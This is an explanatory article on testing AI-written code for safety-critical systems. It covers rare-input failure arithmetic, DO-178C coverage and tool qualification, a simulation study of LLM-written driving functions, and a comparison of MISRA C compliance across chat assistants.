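# How AI-written code behaves on unfamiliar tasks and rare inputs in safety-critical software

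## Unfamiliar tasks, rare inputs and the arithmetic of testing

AI-written code is code that a language model writes from a request in ordinary language. The model may write it in a single reply or work as a coding agent, which can edit files, run programs and revise its code. Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that control aircraft, industrial plants and nuclear reactors. Long before language models appeared, engineers in these fields had to deal with programs that could pass every test and still fail in service, because the tests never included the input that triggered the failure. Language models add another problem, because the request itself may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

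People use "out of distribution" for both unfamiliar tasks and rare inputs, which makes the two problems easy to confuse. The term means rare in, or absent from, the distribution that training or testing drew on, so it is of little use until the speaker names the distribution. The task distribution is the range of programming requests that a model receives, in training or in use. The input distribution is how often each possible input reaches a finished program.

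### One small program

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a function that takes a vehicle's present compass heading and the heading it should turn to, both in degrees, and returns the size of the smaller turn between them. An invented but plausible answer in the programming language Python is:

```
def turn(present, wanted):
    d = wanted - present
    if d > 180:
        d = d - 360
    return abs(d)
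```

The function correctly returns 15 for a turn from 80 to 95 degrees. For a left turn through north, from 10 to 350, the plain difference is 340, the correction subtracts 360, and the function correctly returns 20. The code has no correction for a right turn through north, so from 350 to 10 the plain difference is −340 and the function returns 340 instead of 20.

The engineer's request belongs to the task distribution, and it is a familiar task because angle arithmetic in Python is a very common request. Writing the same function in the in-house language of one manufacturer's steering controller would be an unfamiliar task, even with the same headings as inputs. The pair (350, 10) belongs to the input distribution, and how rare it is depends on the roads. A test vehicle on an east–west track almost never turns through north, while a vehicle on a northbound motorway may do so every few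 minutes.

| Task | Input | In the heading example | How a failure comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Common | Python function, 80 to 95 | Almost any test exposes it |
| Familiar | Rare | Python function, 350 to 10 | Ordinary tests can all pass |
| Unfamiliar | Common | In-house language, 80 to 95 | Almost any test exposes it, if the tester has a working compiler and knows the right answer |
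| Unfamiliar | Rare | In-house language, 350 to 10 | Ordinary tests can all pass, and fewer people are able to review the code |

The rare-input rows matter most for safety. A failure on a common input seldom endangers anyone, because the first few tests expose it. It is also harder to establish whether a task is familiar to a model than whether an input is rare. Anyone with a log file can count inputs, but outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, and a benchmark that looks new may be contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions appear in that data.

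### Failures, and how testers find them

The failure region of a program is the set of inputs on which it gives a wrong result, crashes or hangs. For the heading function, it is every pair in which the present heading exceeds the wanted one by more than 180 degrees. According to the blog post *Good enough reliability models*, a user sees a problem only after three things happen: a developer makes a coding mistake, an input triggers it, and the unintended behaviour spreads far enough to have a visible effect.

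Testing also needs an oracle, which is the person, table of known answers or rule used to judge whether an output is correct. For the heading function, the rule that no answer may exceed 180 catches every failure, and applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An oracle that detects only crashes would catch none of these failures, because the function never crashes. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a test often takes much longer than the program's execution, because someone or something must judge each answer.

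Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. A fuzzer that draws both headings evenly from the full circle hits the failure region of the example once in eight tries. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should return the same output, and treats any difference as evidence of a fault. For the pair (350, 10), a second function that computes the angle by trigonometry would return 20, while the function in the example returns 340. The difference does not show which program is wrong, and the method cannot detect a fault when both programs make the same mistake.

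Tests chosen from the structure of the code can also miss faults. The faulty function passes two tests, 80 to 95 and 10 to 350, that together satisfy even modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A robustness test, which uses invalid, extreme or unexpected inputs, would catch the fault only if its designer thought of north as an extreme.

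### Operational profiles

Only trivial programs can be tested on every input. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, add that a successful run and a failed one may differ by a single input bit out of thousands, so a tester cannot safely assume that similar inputs will give similar results. They propose a statistical approach, in which testers find out what inputs the program will receive in use, draw tests in the same proportions, and treat the results as representative of future use.

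The operational profile is the input distribution that a program meets in actual service. John Musa, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, did much to turn the idea into a routine; Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls it a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". In practice a profile lists operations, which are groups of similar runs, since nobody can list individual inputs. Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, gives a full one for Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Seven everyday operations account for 99% of use. Forwarding a fax has a probability of 0.15, adding a subscriber 0.0005, and recovering from a hardware failure 0.000001. (The published figures add up to 1.000001, presumably through rounding.)

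The project gave 15% of its test cases to fax calls, in line with the profile. Under the same rule, a batch of 1,000 tests would have about one chance in a thousand of including hardware recovery at all. Musa's method therefore weighs how critical an operation is as well as how often it occurs. In *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, Musa and Williams (2014) advise testing each operation at least once unless it is both very improbable and non-critical.

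The same tutorial gives an example that shows the method's appeal and its limits for safety work. Operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%. Each contains ten faults, and a team has ten hours to remove them at one hour per fault. If the team splits its time equally, five faults remain in each operation, which the tutorial weights by use as 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 "operational" faults. If the team follows the profile, spending nine hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, and the weighted total falls to 1.8. This is clearly better for a telephone service, but few engineers would accept nine remaining faults in B if it were an emergency stop.

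Musa and Williams list system logs, field data from an earlier release and business records as sources for the frequencies, with estimates as the fallback. A new product has no logs. Even a careful profile can be wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that the reliability of a large industrial system in beta test (trial use before general release) differed from what its developers had expected from testing, and attributes the gap to differences in operational profile.

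### Failure probability

The failure probability of a program is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in the failure region. To calculate it, divide the inputs into classes that do not overlap. Let *s* be the share of inputs that belong to a class and *f* the fraction of that class on which the program fails. Then, over *k* classes,

P(failure) = *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*f*ₖ

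The heading function needs only two classes of input. The first contains pairs of headings whose plain difference exceeds 180 degrees, so that the shorter turn passes through north. The function fails on half of these if left and right turns are equally common. The second class contains all other pairs, and the function never fails on them. Suppose north-crossing pairs make up 1 in 10,000 inputs in testing and 1 in 50 in service.

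| Source of the inputs | Share that crosses north | Failure rate in that class | Failure probability | Chance that 1,000 random tests all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded test drives | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.00005 | about 95% |
| Service | 1 in 50 | 50% | 0.01 | about 0.004% |
| Fuzzer, headings drawn evenly | 1 in 4 | 50% | 0.125 | practically nil |

The code is identical in every row. A team that draws 1,000 tests from its recorded drives will most likely see no failures, yet the same function will fail on one service input in a hundred, which is 200 times the expected rate in testing. The fuzzer finds the fault almost at once, but its failure rate of one in eight does not predict the rate in service either. Fuzzing is good at showing that a failure region exists, but a tester still needs the operational profile to learn how much the region matters.

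The failure rate within a class also depends on the mix of inputs in it. If a vehicle's route crosses north only on right-hand turns, the function fails on every input in the class and the failure probability in service doubles to 0.02. A profile that records "turns through north" without their direction would not show this.

### What a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a program passes *n* tests drawn independently from some distribution, and let *p* be its unknown failure probability on that distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the expression with which Butler and Finelli begin their own analysis. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

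(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

So 1,000 passed tests give an upper bound of about 0.003. If the true failure probability were higher, the chance of passing all 1,000 would have been less than 5%. The heading function's true failure probability is 0.00005 on the recorded drives, well below the bound, but 0.01 in service, more than three times the bound. The team's arithmetic was correct, but the bound applies only to inputs like those on the recorded drives. If the team had drawn its tests from service, about 300 would have given it a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

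*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1999) defines the population for software testing as the set of all possible scenarios of use, each at its true frequency. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to test in one environment and predict reliability in another. Prediction is still possible when testers change the frequencies deliberately and know the size of the change. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers cut out repetitive cases to find faults faster. With a compression factor of two, they expect half as many failures per hour in operation as in test.

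The bound also depends on what share of failures the oracle detects. If it detects only half, 3/*n* is the bound on the rate of detected failures, and the bound for all failures is 6/*n*.

### One failure per billion hours

Aviation's limit of less than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation is the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind, according to Littlewood and Strigini. They note that for civil transport aircraft it formally excludes software faults. Even at that rate, they report, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on board.

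For software that runs continuously, the 3/*n* rule applies with *n* counted in hours instead of tests. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines in parallel would still need 342 years each, and they would all have to receive inputs in the same proportions as in real service.

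Butler and Finelli, then at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the ways around this problem and ruled out most of them. They used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. For a system that just meets this target, they calculated that the expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

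Butler and Finelli tried to extrapolate a program's reliability from its early improvement as bugs were removed. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 per input as its developers removed six bugs. At ten inputs per second, the ten-hour target corresponds to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

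Redundancy looks more promising. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the voted system fails on about three in a trillion. That figure depends on the absence of common-mode failures, in which separately written programs fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli show how easily testing could miss them. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts coincident failures at around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no coincident failures, and the engineers would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about a thousand.

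Butler and Finelli themselves point out the one real gap in the argument. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, even the ten-hour target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. They considered such systems outside their subject, since flight controls take ten or more inputs a second. But protection systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, receive inputs less often. Under the 3/*n* rule, a target of one failure in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 tests without a failure, which is a lot of work but quite possible. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

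Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same limit with a different argument. They ask what a rational observer should believe after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability of surviving a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀ this is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure, this observer must first see 10⁹ hours without failure. A stronger prior belief shortens the test only by replacing evidence that the test would have supplied. In their example, someone who wants a median of a million hours and will test for a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before testing begins.

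Repairs make high confidence harder to establish because nobody can put a limit on the harm a bad fix might do. After a change, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain that confidence except another long run without failure. On a strict reading, failure-free hours are evidence only for the version that was running. A coding agent that revises a program many times a day is in no better position than a human programmer.

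The faults left after ordinary debugging might be too rare to matter. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems, almost certainly those that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that Adams's data are still valuable because most collections of fault reports contain no measure of use. IBM had one because it charged customers by machine usage. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from fixing a small number of high-rate defects found early, and that a typical user of mature code is better off leaving most other defects until they cause trouble.

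That is sensible advice for office computing. But a fault that occurs once in 5,000 years has a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so if its effect were catastrophic, that fault alone would be more than 20 times over the 10⁻⁹ target. Across 5,000 machines in constant use, it would occur about once a year.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

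The remaining argument for trusting the software is that a method that has produced good programs before should produce another. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects and the observer has no other information, the expected probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twenty successes out of twenty, the chance of failure is still about one in 22, far higher than one in a billion. The formula also assumes that the new project comes from the same population as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. They had human teams in mind. When a language model writes the code, "the same population" means the task distribution, so past successes may not count for an unfamiliar request.

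## How aircraft and vehicle software is tested, and AI-written code under those rules

Since neither testing nor a good track record can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours, aviation authorities judge software largely by how its developers specified, reviewed and tested it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to meet their rules. It was written with human programmers and conventional code generators in mind, but most of its requirements concern the finished code and the evidence about it, so they apply in much the same way to code written by a language model.

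### Tests that come from requirements

Under DO-178C, the level of a piece of software depends on the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | Statements |
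| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

An objective is a claim the developers must support with evidence, for example that the requirements are accurate or that the tests cover them. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but someone other than the author must check 30 objectives at Level A and 18 at Level B. DO-178C sets no minimum number of tests. The number depends on the requirements, because each requirement needs its own tests.

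Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, worked through most of a Level B project for a drone that must detect other aircraft and steer away from them. The team broke the system's requirements down into 16 high-level and then 32 low-level requirements. One low-level requirement is to check that the sensor inputs for detection range and horizontal and vertical fields of view lie within safe limits. The team then drew the design in Simulink, a graphical modelling program, used its Embedded Coder to translate the diagrams into C, and wrote the connecting code by hand. No language model wrote the code. They linked the functions in the code back to the high-level and low-level requirements.

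Suppose the permitted detection range runs from 1 to 20 kilometres (the figures are invented). Possible values then fall into three equivalence classes, sets of inputs that the program should treat alike: below 1, from 1 to 20, and above 20. A tester picks at least one value from each class. The tester also picks boundary values, which are 1, 20 and their nearest neighbours, because programmers often write "less than" where they mean "less than or equal to". Tests that use values from the two outer classes are robustness tests. DO-178C lists other robustness tests, including start-up under abnormal conditions, corrupted data from other systems, missed time limits, and changes of state that the requirements forbid.

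A tester can't be sure that the program treats every value in a class alike. A fault can also depend on the combination of values, as it does in the heading function, which gives wrong answers for right turns through north. Both of its inputs run from 0 to 359 degrees. A tester who moves one heading to each extreme while holding the other at 180 gets four correct answers. Extreme values expose the fault only when the two headings are at opposite ends of the range. For a turn from 359 to 0, the function returns 359 instead of 1.

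### Structural coverage and MC/DC

While the requirements-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Full statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once. Full decision coverage means that every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, has come out both true and false. A gap in coverage usually means that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no requirement. Developers have to find or write the requirement before they add a test, or else remove the code. They may not add a test just to reach a line that hasn't run.

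MC/DC goes inside the decision. Take a drone that should command an avoidance manoeuvre if its avoidance system is armed and another aircraft is either near or closing fast:

A and (B or C)

Here A stands for "armed", B for "near" and C for "closing". Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough.

| Test | A: armed | B: near | C: closing | Manoeuvre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
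| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition, showing that the outcome changes when that condition changes. B affects the outcome only when A is true and C is false, so its pair must be TTF and TFF. C affects the outcome only when A is true and B is false, so its pair must be TFT and TFF. Both pairs use TFF, so together they need three tests. A affects the outcome whenever B or C is true, so FTF can be paired with the existing TTF, bringing the total to four tests.

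This is the strict form of the criterion, called unique-cause MC/DC, because only the condition being tested changes within a pair. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) gives a method that always needs one more test than there are conditions, provided each condition appears only once in the decision. A decision with ten conditions then takes 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination. Lee cites an analysis of avionics software in which only 70 of 20,256 decisions contained a repeated condition.

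Coverage depends on how a programmer writes the code, as repeated conditions show. For example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" always gives the same result as "A and (B or C)", but A appears twice in the longer version. A tester can't change one appearance while holding the other fixed, so unique-cause MC/DC is impossible for that version. A looser form, masking MC/DC, allows other conditions to change as long as they don't affect the outcome. Lee reports that Rajan and colleagues criticize masking MC/DC because developers can restructure code to make coverage easier to reach.

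The four tests catch many mistakes, but not all. If the programmer leaves out A, the test FTF wrongly triggers a manoeuvre, and if the programmer writes "and" between B and C, TTF fails to trigger one. But suppose the code commands a manoeuvre when the other aircraft is near or closing fast but not both. All four tests pass, and they satisfy MC/DC even on this faulty code, because none of them makes B and C true together. The drone would then do nothing about an aircraft that is both near and closing fast, a case that a tester working from the requirement might well choose first.

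### A check that nobody wrote

Coverage has a more basic limit when the fault is missing code. Suppose the sensor's record of each nearby aircraft, its track, also contains a flag named "stale", which the sensor sets when its data are too old to trust. A requirement forbids manoeuvres based on stale data. A programmer, human or not, writes:

```
def avoid(armed, track):
    return armed and (track.near or track.closing)
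```

The function never reads the flag. The same four tests, all with fresh data, still give it 100% statement, decision and MC/DC coverage, because coverage measures only code that exists. If the programmer had written "armed and not track.stale and (track.near or track.closing)", the decision would have four conditions and MC/DC would need at least five tests, including two that differ only in the flag. Full coverage therefore requires testing the flag only if the programmer remembered to check it in the code.

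DO-178C guards against this omission with requirements-based tests. The tester reads the requirement about stale data, sets the flag, and expects no manoeuvre. This exposes the omission only if the system is armed and the other aircraft is near or closing, so that the flag alone should prevent the manoeuvre. If the other aircraft is neither near nor closing, the faulty function still returns the correct answer, "no", and the test passes.

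Stale data is harder to test for if no requirement mentions it. A robustness test might still feed the function old data, since testers following DO-178C are expected to consider failures in what other systems send. But the tester would have no basis for passing or failing the result, because no document states whether a manoeuvre based on old data is wrong. At best, the test leads someone to add a requirement that settles this. A requirement can also come close without covering stale data. In one from Zrelli and colleagues, the detection function reads the sensor when its status is active, but an active sensor can still repeat old data.

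Their project also shows that gaps in requirements are not rare, even in careful work. Before writing code, the team modelled the high-level requirements in Alloy, a tool that searches small models of a system for counterexamples. It found a scenario in which the system had identified a collision threat but started no manoeuvre. Zrelli and colleagues traced this to two requirements and rewrote both. One was vague about when to begin a manoeuvre, and the other did not rank simultaneous threats. Tests based on the original wording could not have established the correct behaviour.

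Language models can make this problem worse if developers use them to write requirements from existing code. *Introduction AI based tooling* (June 2026), a workshop presentation from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-related systems, lists this as one use of AI. Applied to the function above, that method would most likely produce a requirement without the stale flag. The code would then match its requirements and pass its tests with complete coverage, even though the flag was still missing.

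### Cars and industrial systems

Other industries use similar methods with different labels. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial control and protection systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SIL). For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, however, the standard relies mainly on lists of techniques, not measured failure rates.

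DO-178C mandates MC/DC at its highest level. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 highly recommend it at their top levels and recommend it lower down, and a team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify its choice. Lee writes that all three standards mandate MC/DC at their highest levels, which is a little too strong for ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. ISO 26262 also recommends using equivalence classes and boundary values to design tests. At ASIL D it highly recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a value inside the software. One obvious test would be to substitute an old sensor reading, though testers would have to think of it.

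### Tool qualification

The same tests apply whether a person or a language model wrote the code. The remaining question is whether developers may rely on the model's work without checking it in full.

Under DO-178C's general rules for tools, developers can check a tool's output as thoroughly as hand-written work, in which case the tool needs no special approval. Alternatively, they can qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is reliable enough to justify skipping or automating some of the checks. A companion standard, DO-330, sets five levels of qualification. The strictest applies to a generator whose unchecked output becomes Level A software, and it requires evidence comparable to that for Level A software itself. Tools that only check code fall under less strict levels because they can miss a fault but cannot insert one.

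So DO-178C does not forbid code from a language model, provided that the developers fully verify it. Generating code quickly does not reduce the cost of testing, which often takes more than half of a project's budget, according to Lee. Models would save more if they also wrote the tests or carried out the reviews, but developers who relied on that work without checking it would have to qualify the model.

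EASA (2026) took much the same position on AI tools in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. The paper proposes that tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, an organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper covers AI-based tools in general rather than code generators specifically, and it does not define what counts as independent. A second language model that reviews the first one's code is formally separate, but the two may miss the same errors if they learned from similar code.

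Most other recent regulatory work concerns AI that operates inside an aircraft or supports its crew, rather than ordinary code written by AI. EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment, adding reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Work on rules for particular areas of aviation was still under way in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In its roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA advises working within existing aviation safety requirements and treating AI as a tool, with clear responsibility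 for its use. For AI-written code, that advice implies following DO-178C.

Committees are also drafting standards on AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the same workshop, notes that the draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324, a joint European and American aviation standard on AI planned for publication at the end of 2026.

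It is doubtful that anyone could qualify a language model as a code generator at present. The introductory ELISA presentation, which comes from a workshop and not a regulator, objects that a model's results are probabilistic, while qualification expects a tool to be predictable. It also questions how anyone would learn what the model was trained on or estimate its error rates, and it advises keeping a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. The predictability objection is easier to meet, since developers can often get repeatable output by fixing a model's settings. It is harder to say what a qualification test would have to cover. Testers can work through the fixed set of blocks used to build a conventional generator's input diagrams, but they have no such list for a language model, which accepts any request in ordinary language.

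EASA warns in its September paper that merely placing a human in the loop is not enough, though it is referring to the operation of AI systems. In code review, a human may not notice a missing check because nothing in the code shows that it is missing.

### Driving code checked in simulation

In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (2025), Nouri, Andersson and colleagues from Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg tried out one form of automatic checking. They asked six models to write Python code for two driving functions. One was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and is a mature function with plenty of public code and documentation. The other avoids a collision by changing lanes when braking cannot prevent it. The researchers chose this second function partly because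 far less public material about it exists, to reduce the risk that the models had seen similar code in training.

A model first received a description of the function and of the simulator's programming interface. A program then ran the model's code in esmini, a traffic simulator that Volvo also uses to check real functions, and turned the numerical logs into a short report in plain English. One such report could be that the car had collided with a named vehicle at 13.3 seconds. The model received this report, its own code and descriptions of the scenarios, and had one chance to correct the code. The researchers started this cycle 20 times for each combination of function and model. The tests checked three safety requirements: no collision, no leaving the road, and no lane change without an imminent collision.

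The researchers tested the evasive manoeuvre in seven scenarios. In three of them, another car cuts in and brakes, at 120, 80 and 40 kilometres per hour, leaving a gap of 0.4 seconds, or about 13 metres at the highest speed. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping assumes that a skilled driver takes 0.75 seconds to begin reacting. The researchers held the car's speed constant, so the code could avoid a collision only by changing lanes. Two further scenarios put a vehicle in the left lane, either standing still ahead or driving alongside. The last two contain no danger, and the code fails if it changes lanes.

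| Model | Cruise control: versions that passed everything | Evasive manoeuvre: versions that passed everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 1 | 0 |
| Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0 each | 0 each |

GPT-4 produced 40 versions of the evasive manoeuvre. The third version passed six of the seven scenarios, but the first to pass all seven was the 26th, a correction of code that had passed only four. Feedback helped, but not reliably. Three of the 20 corrections would not run, and three more crashed in some scenarios. The other 14 raised the number of passed tests by 9.2% on average, but only five were actual improvements. The program that compared versions kept the best one so far, so a bad correction did not replace a better version. The process took less than an hour per function.

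These results fit the idea that models do worse on unfamiliar tasks. But the evasive manoeuvre is also the more complex function, and Nouri and colleagues acknowledge that either its unfamiliarity or its complexity could explain the gap. A fair test would need a function that is unfamiliar but no harder. The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023. The five others are small enough to run on a company's own machines, and their tighter limits on input length may explain why corrections did not help them. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what current models could do with the same cycle.

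The two successful versions had also passed very few tests. Even if the seven scenarios were random draws from real traffic, seven passes would show only that the failure probability was below about 35%, with 95% confidence. The scenarios were not random draws, and the researchers found the two versions by trying 40 on those same seven scenarios, which they had described to the model in the correction step. Some of the passing code may therefore work only in those scenarios. A car maker would need to test either version on new scenarios, drawn from the three safety requirements, before trusting it. The simulator also gave the code the position and speed of every vehicle, so the tests could not have revealed a missing check for stale data.

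The method can still be useful for its intended purpose, which was to try out ideas in the concept phase and expose vague requirements early. Eleven specialists from two car makers, with an average of 12 years' experience, watched a demonstration. Seven rated the tool very useful and the other four rated it useful. They insisted on human review and testing for production code, but said that human-written code has similar faults and that the checks now used for it would suit AI-written code. Some found AI-written code easier to review than a colleague's. No human programmer attempted the same two functions under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether people would have needed fewer attempts.

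The specialists' view is consistent with a point that Nouri and colleagues make about the development process. Liu and colleagues had earlier proposed a shorter process for AI-written safety software, without separate stages for system design and system testing. Nouri and colleagues reject this, arguing that a complex system needs to be split into levels and modules whatever tool writes the code, because reviewers and, in Nouri and colleagues' experience, language models can handle only limited complexity.

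### MISRA C compliance and working code

Production software for cars and aircraft is more often written in C than in Python, and C lets a program read or write memory it should not access. Many companies therefore follow MISRA C, a set of coding rules that began in the British motor industry. The rules ban or discourage constructs that are error-prone or whose behaviour C leaves undefined. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, can check most of them. Developers must always follow mandatory rules, may break required rules only with a written justification, and can treat advisory rules as recommendations.

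In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, Öztop (2026) tested whether models can follow these rules and still write working code. In December 2025, six AI systems each wrote two routines three times, producing 36 files. The prompts demanded full MISRA C compliance. Öztop compiled each file, ran it on one test input, and counted violations of the 2012 rules with the analyser PC-lint Plus.

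One routine, CRC16, computes a 16-bit checksum that reveals damaged data. It is short and very common in public code. The other, Consistent Overhead Byte Stuffing (COBS), removes all zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark where the message ends. It replaces each zero with a count of the distance to the next one. The 12 bytes of Öztop's test input, in hexadecimal, are

45 00 00 3C 1A 00 40 06 BB 00 12 34

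and the correct encoding has 13 bytes and no zeros:

02 45 01 03 3C 1A 04 40 06 BB 03 12 34

The routine has to track its position in two regions of memory at once, and the prompt also required it to check that the output fits.

| System | CRC16: violations per file | CRC16: passed first time | COBS: violations per file | COBS: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
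| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3, then 3 of 3 after a correction |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

The analyser found 23 violations in the 18 checksum files and 132 in the 18 COBS files, none of a mandatory rule. On COBS, Claude's code had the fewest violations but was the least likely to work, while ChatGPT's had more violations but always worked. Öztop calls this a compliance paradox and suggests that Claude may have prioritised following the coding standard over implementing the algorithm correctly.

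A simpler reason the two measures can disagree is that MISRA C governs the form of the code, and the analyser has no information about what COBS should produce, so code that follows every rule can still write a wrong byte. More than half of the COBS violations (68 of 132) were of one advisory rule, which recommends that a function have a single exit point. A routine that returns as soon as the output buffer is full breaks this rule but may work correctly. Öztop notes that early returns are normal practice in public C code, so a model that learned from such code will tend to write them regardless of the prompt.

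Extra code can also lead to more analyser warnings. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot each wrote a decoder that nobody had requested. ChatGPT sensibly used its decoder to confirm that its encoding could be reversed, but in a DO-178C project the developers would have to justify the decoder or remove it, because it has no corresponding requirement.

The evidence for a real trade-off is weak because it comes mainly from comparing three files from Claude with three from ChatGPT on one task. If the two were equally likely to fail and two of the six files failed, both failures would be Claude's one time in five by chance. The pattern reverses on the checksum task, where Claude had the most violations and a perfect functional record. Microsoft Copilot had by far the most violations on COBS but did not have the best functional record.

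Some of the failures are open to question. Claude's two failing encoders added extra zeros. If those zeros came at the end of the output, they may have been the message separator that the prompt mentions and some COBS routines append. DeepSeek's one failure came from an error in its test code, not its encoder. It is also unclear which Claude and Gemini models were tested. The report names "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", but no model of that name existed in December 2025, and it lists Gemini as 3 Pro in the text but 2.0 Flash in the references.

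Öztop had no human-written files for comparison. The drone project allows a rough comparison because Zrelli and colleagues checked their code against the same edition of MISRA C. Their first scan, of code from a conventional generator and human programmers, also found multiple violations of required rules, which they removed over several rounds. First drafts can therefore contain violations whether or not a language model wrote them. Öztop's systems worked through ordinary chat windows and did not receive the analyser's report, so they had no such rounds for MISRA compliance. A coding agent could run the analyser and revise its code until the violations were gone.

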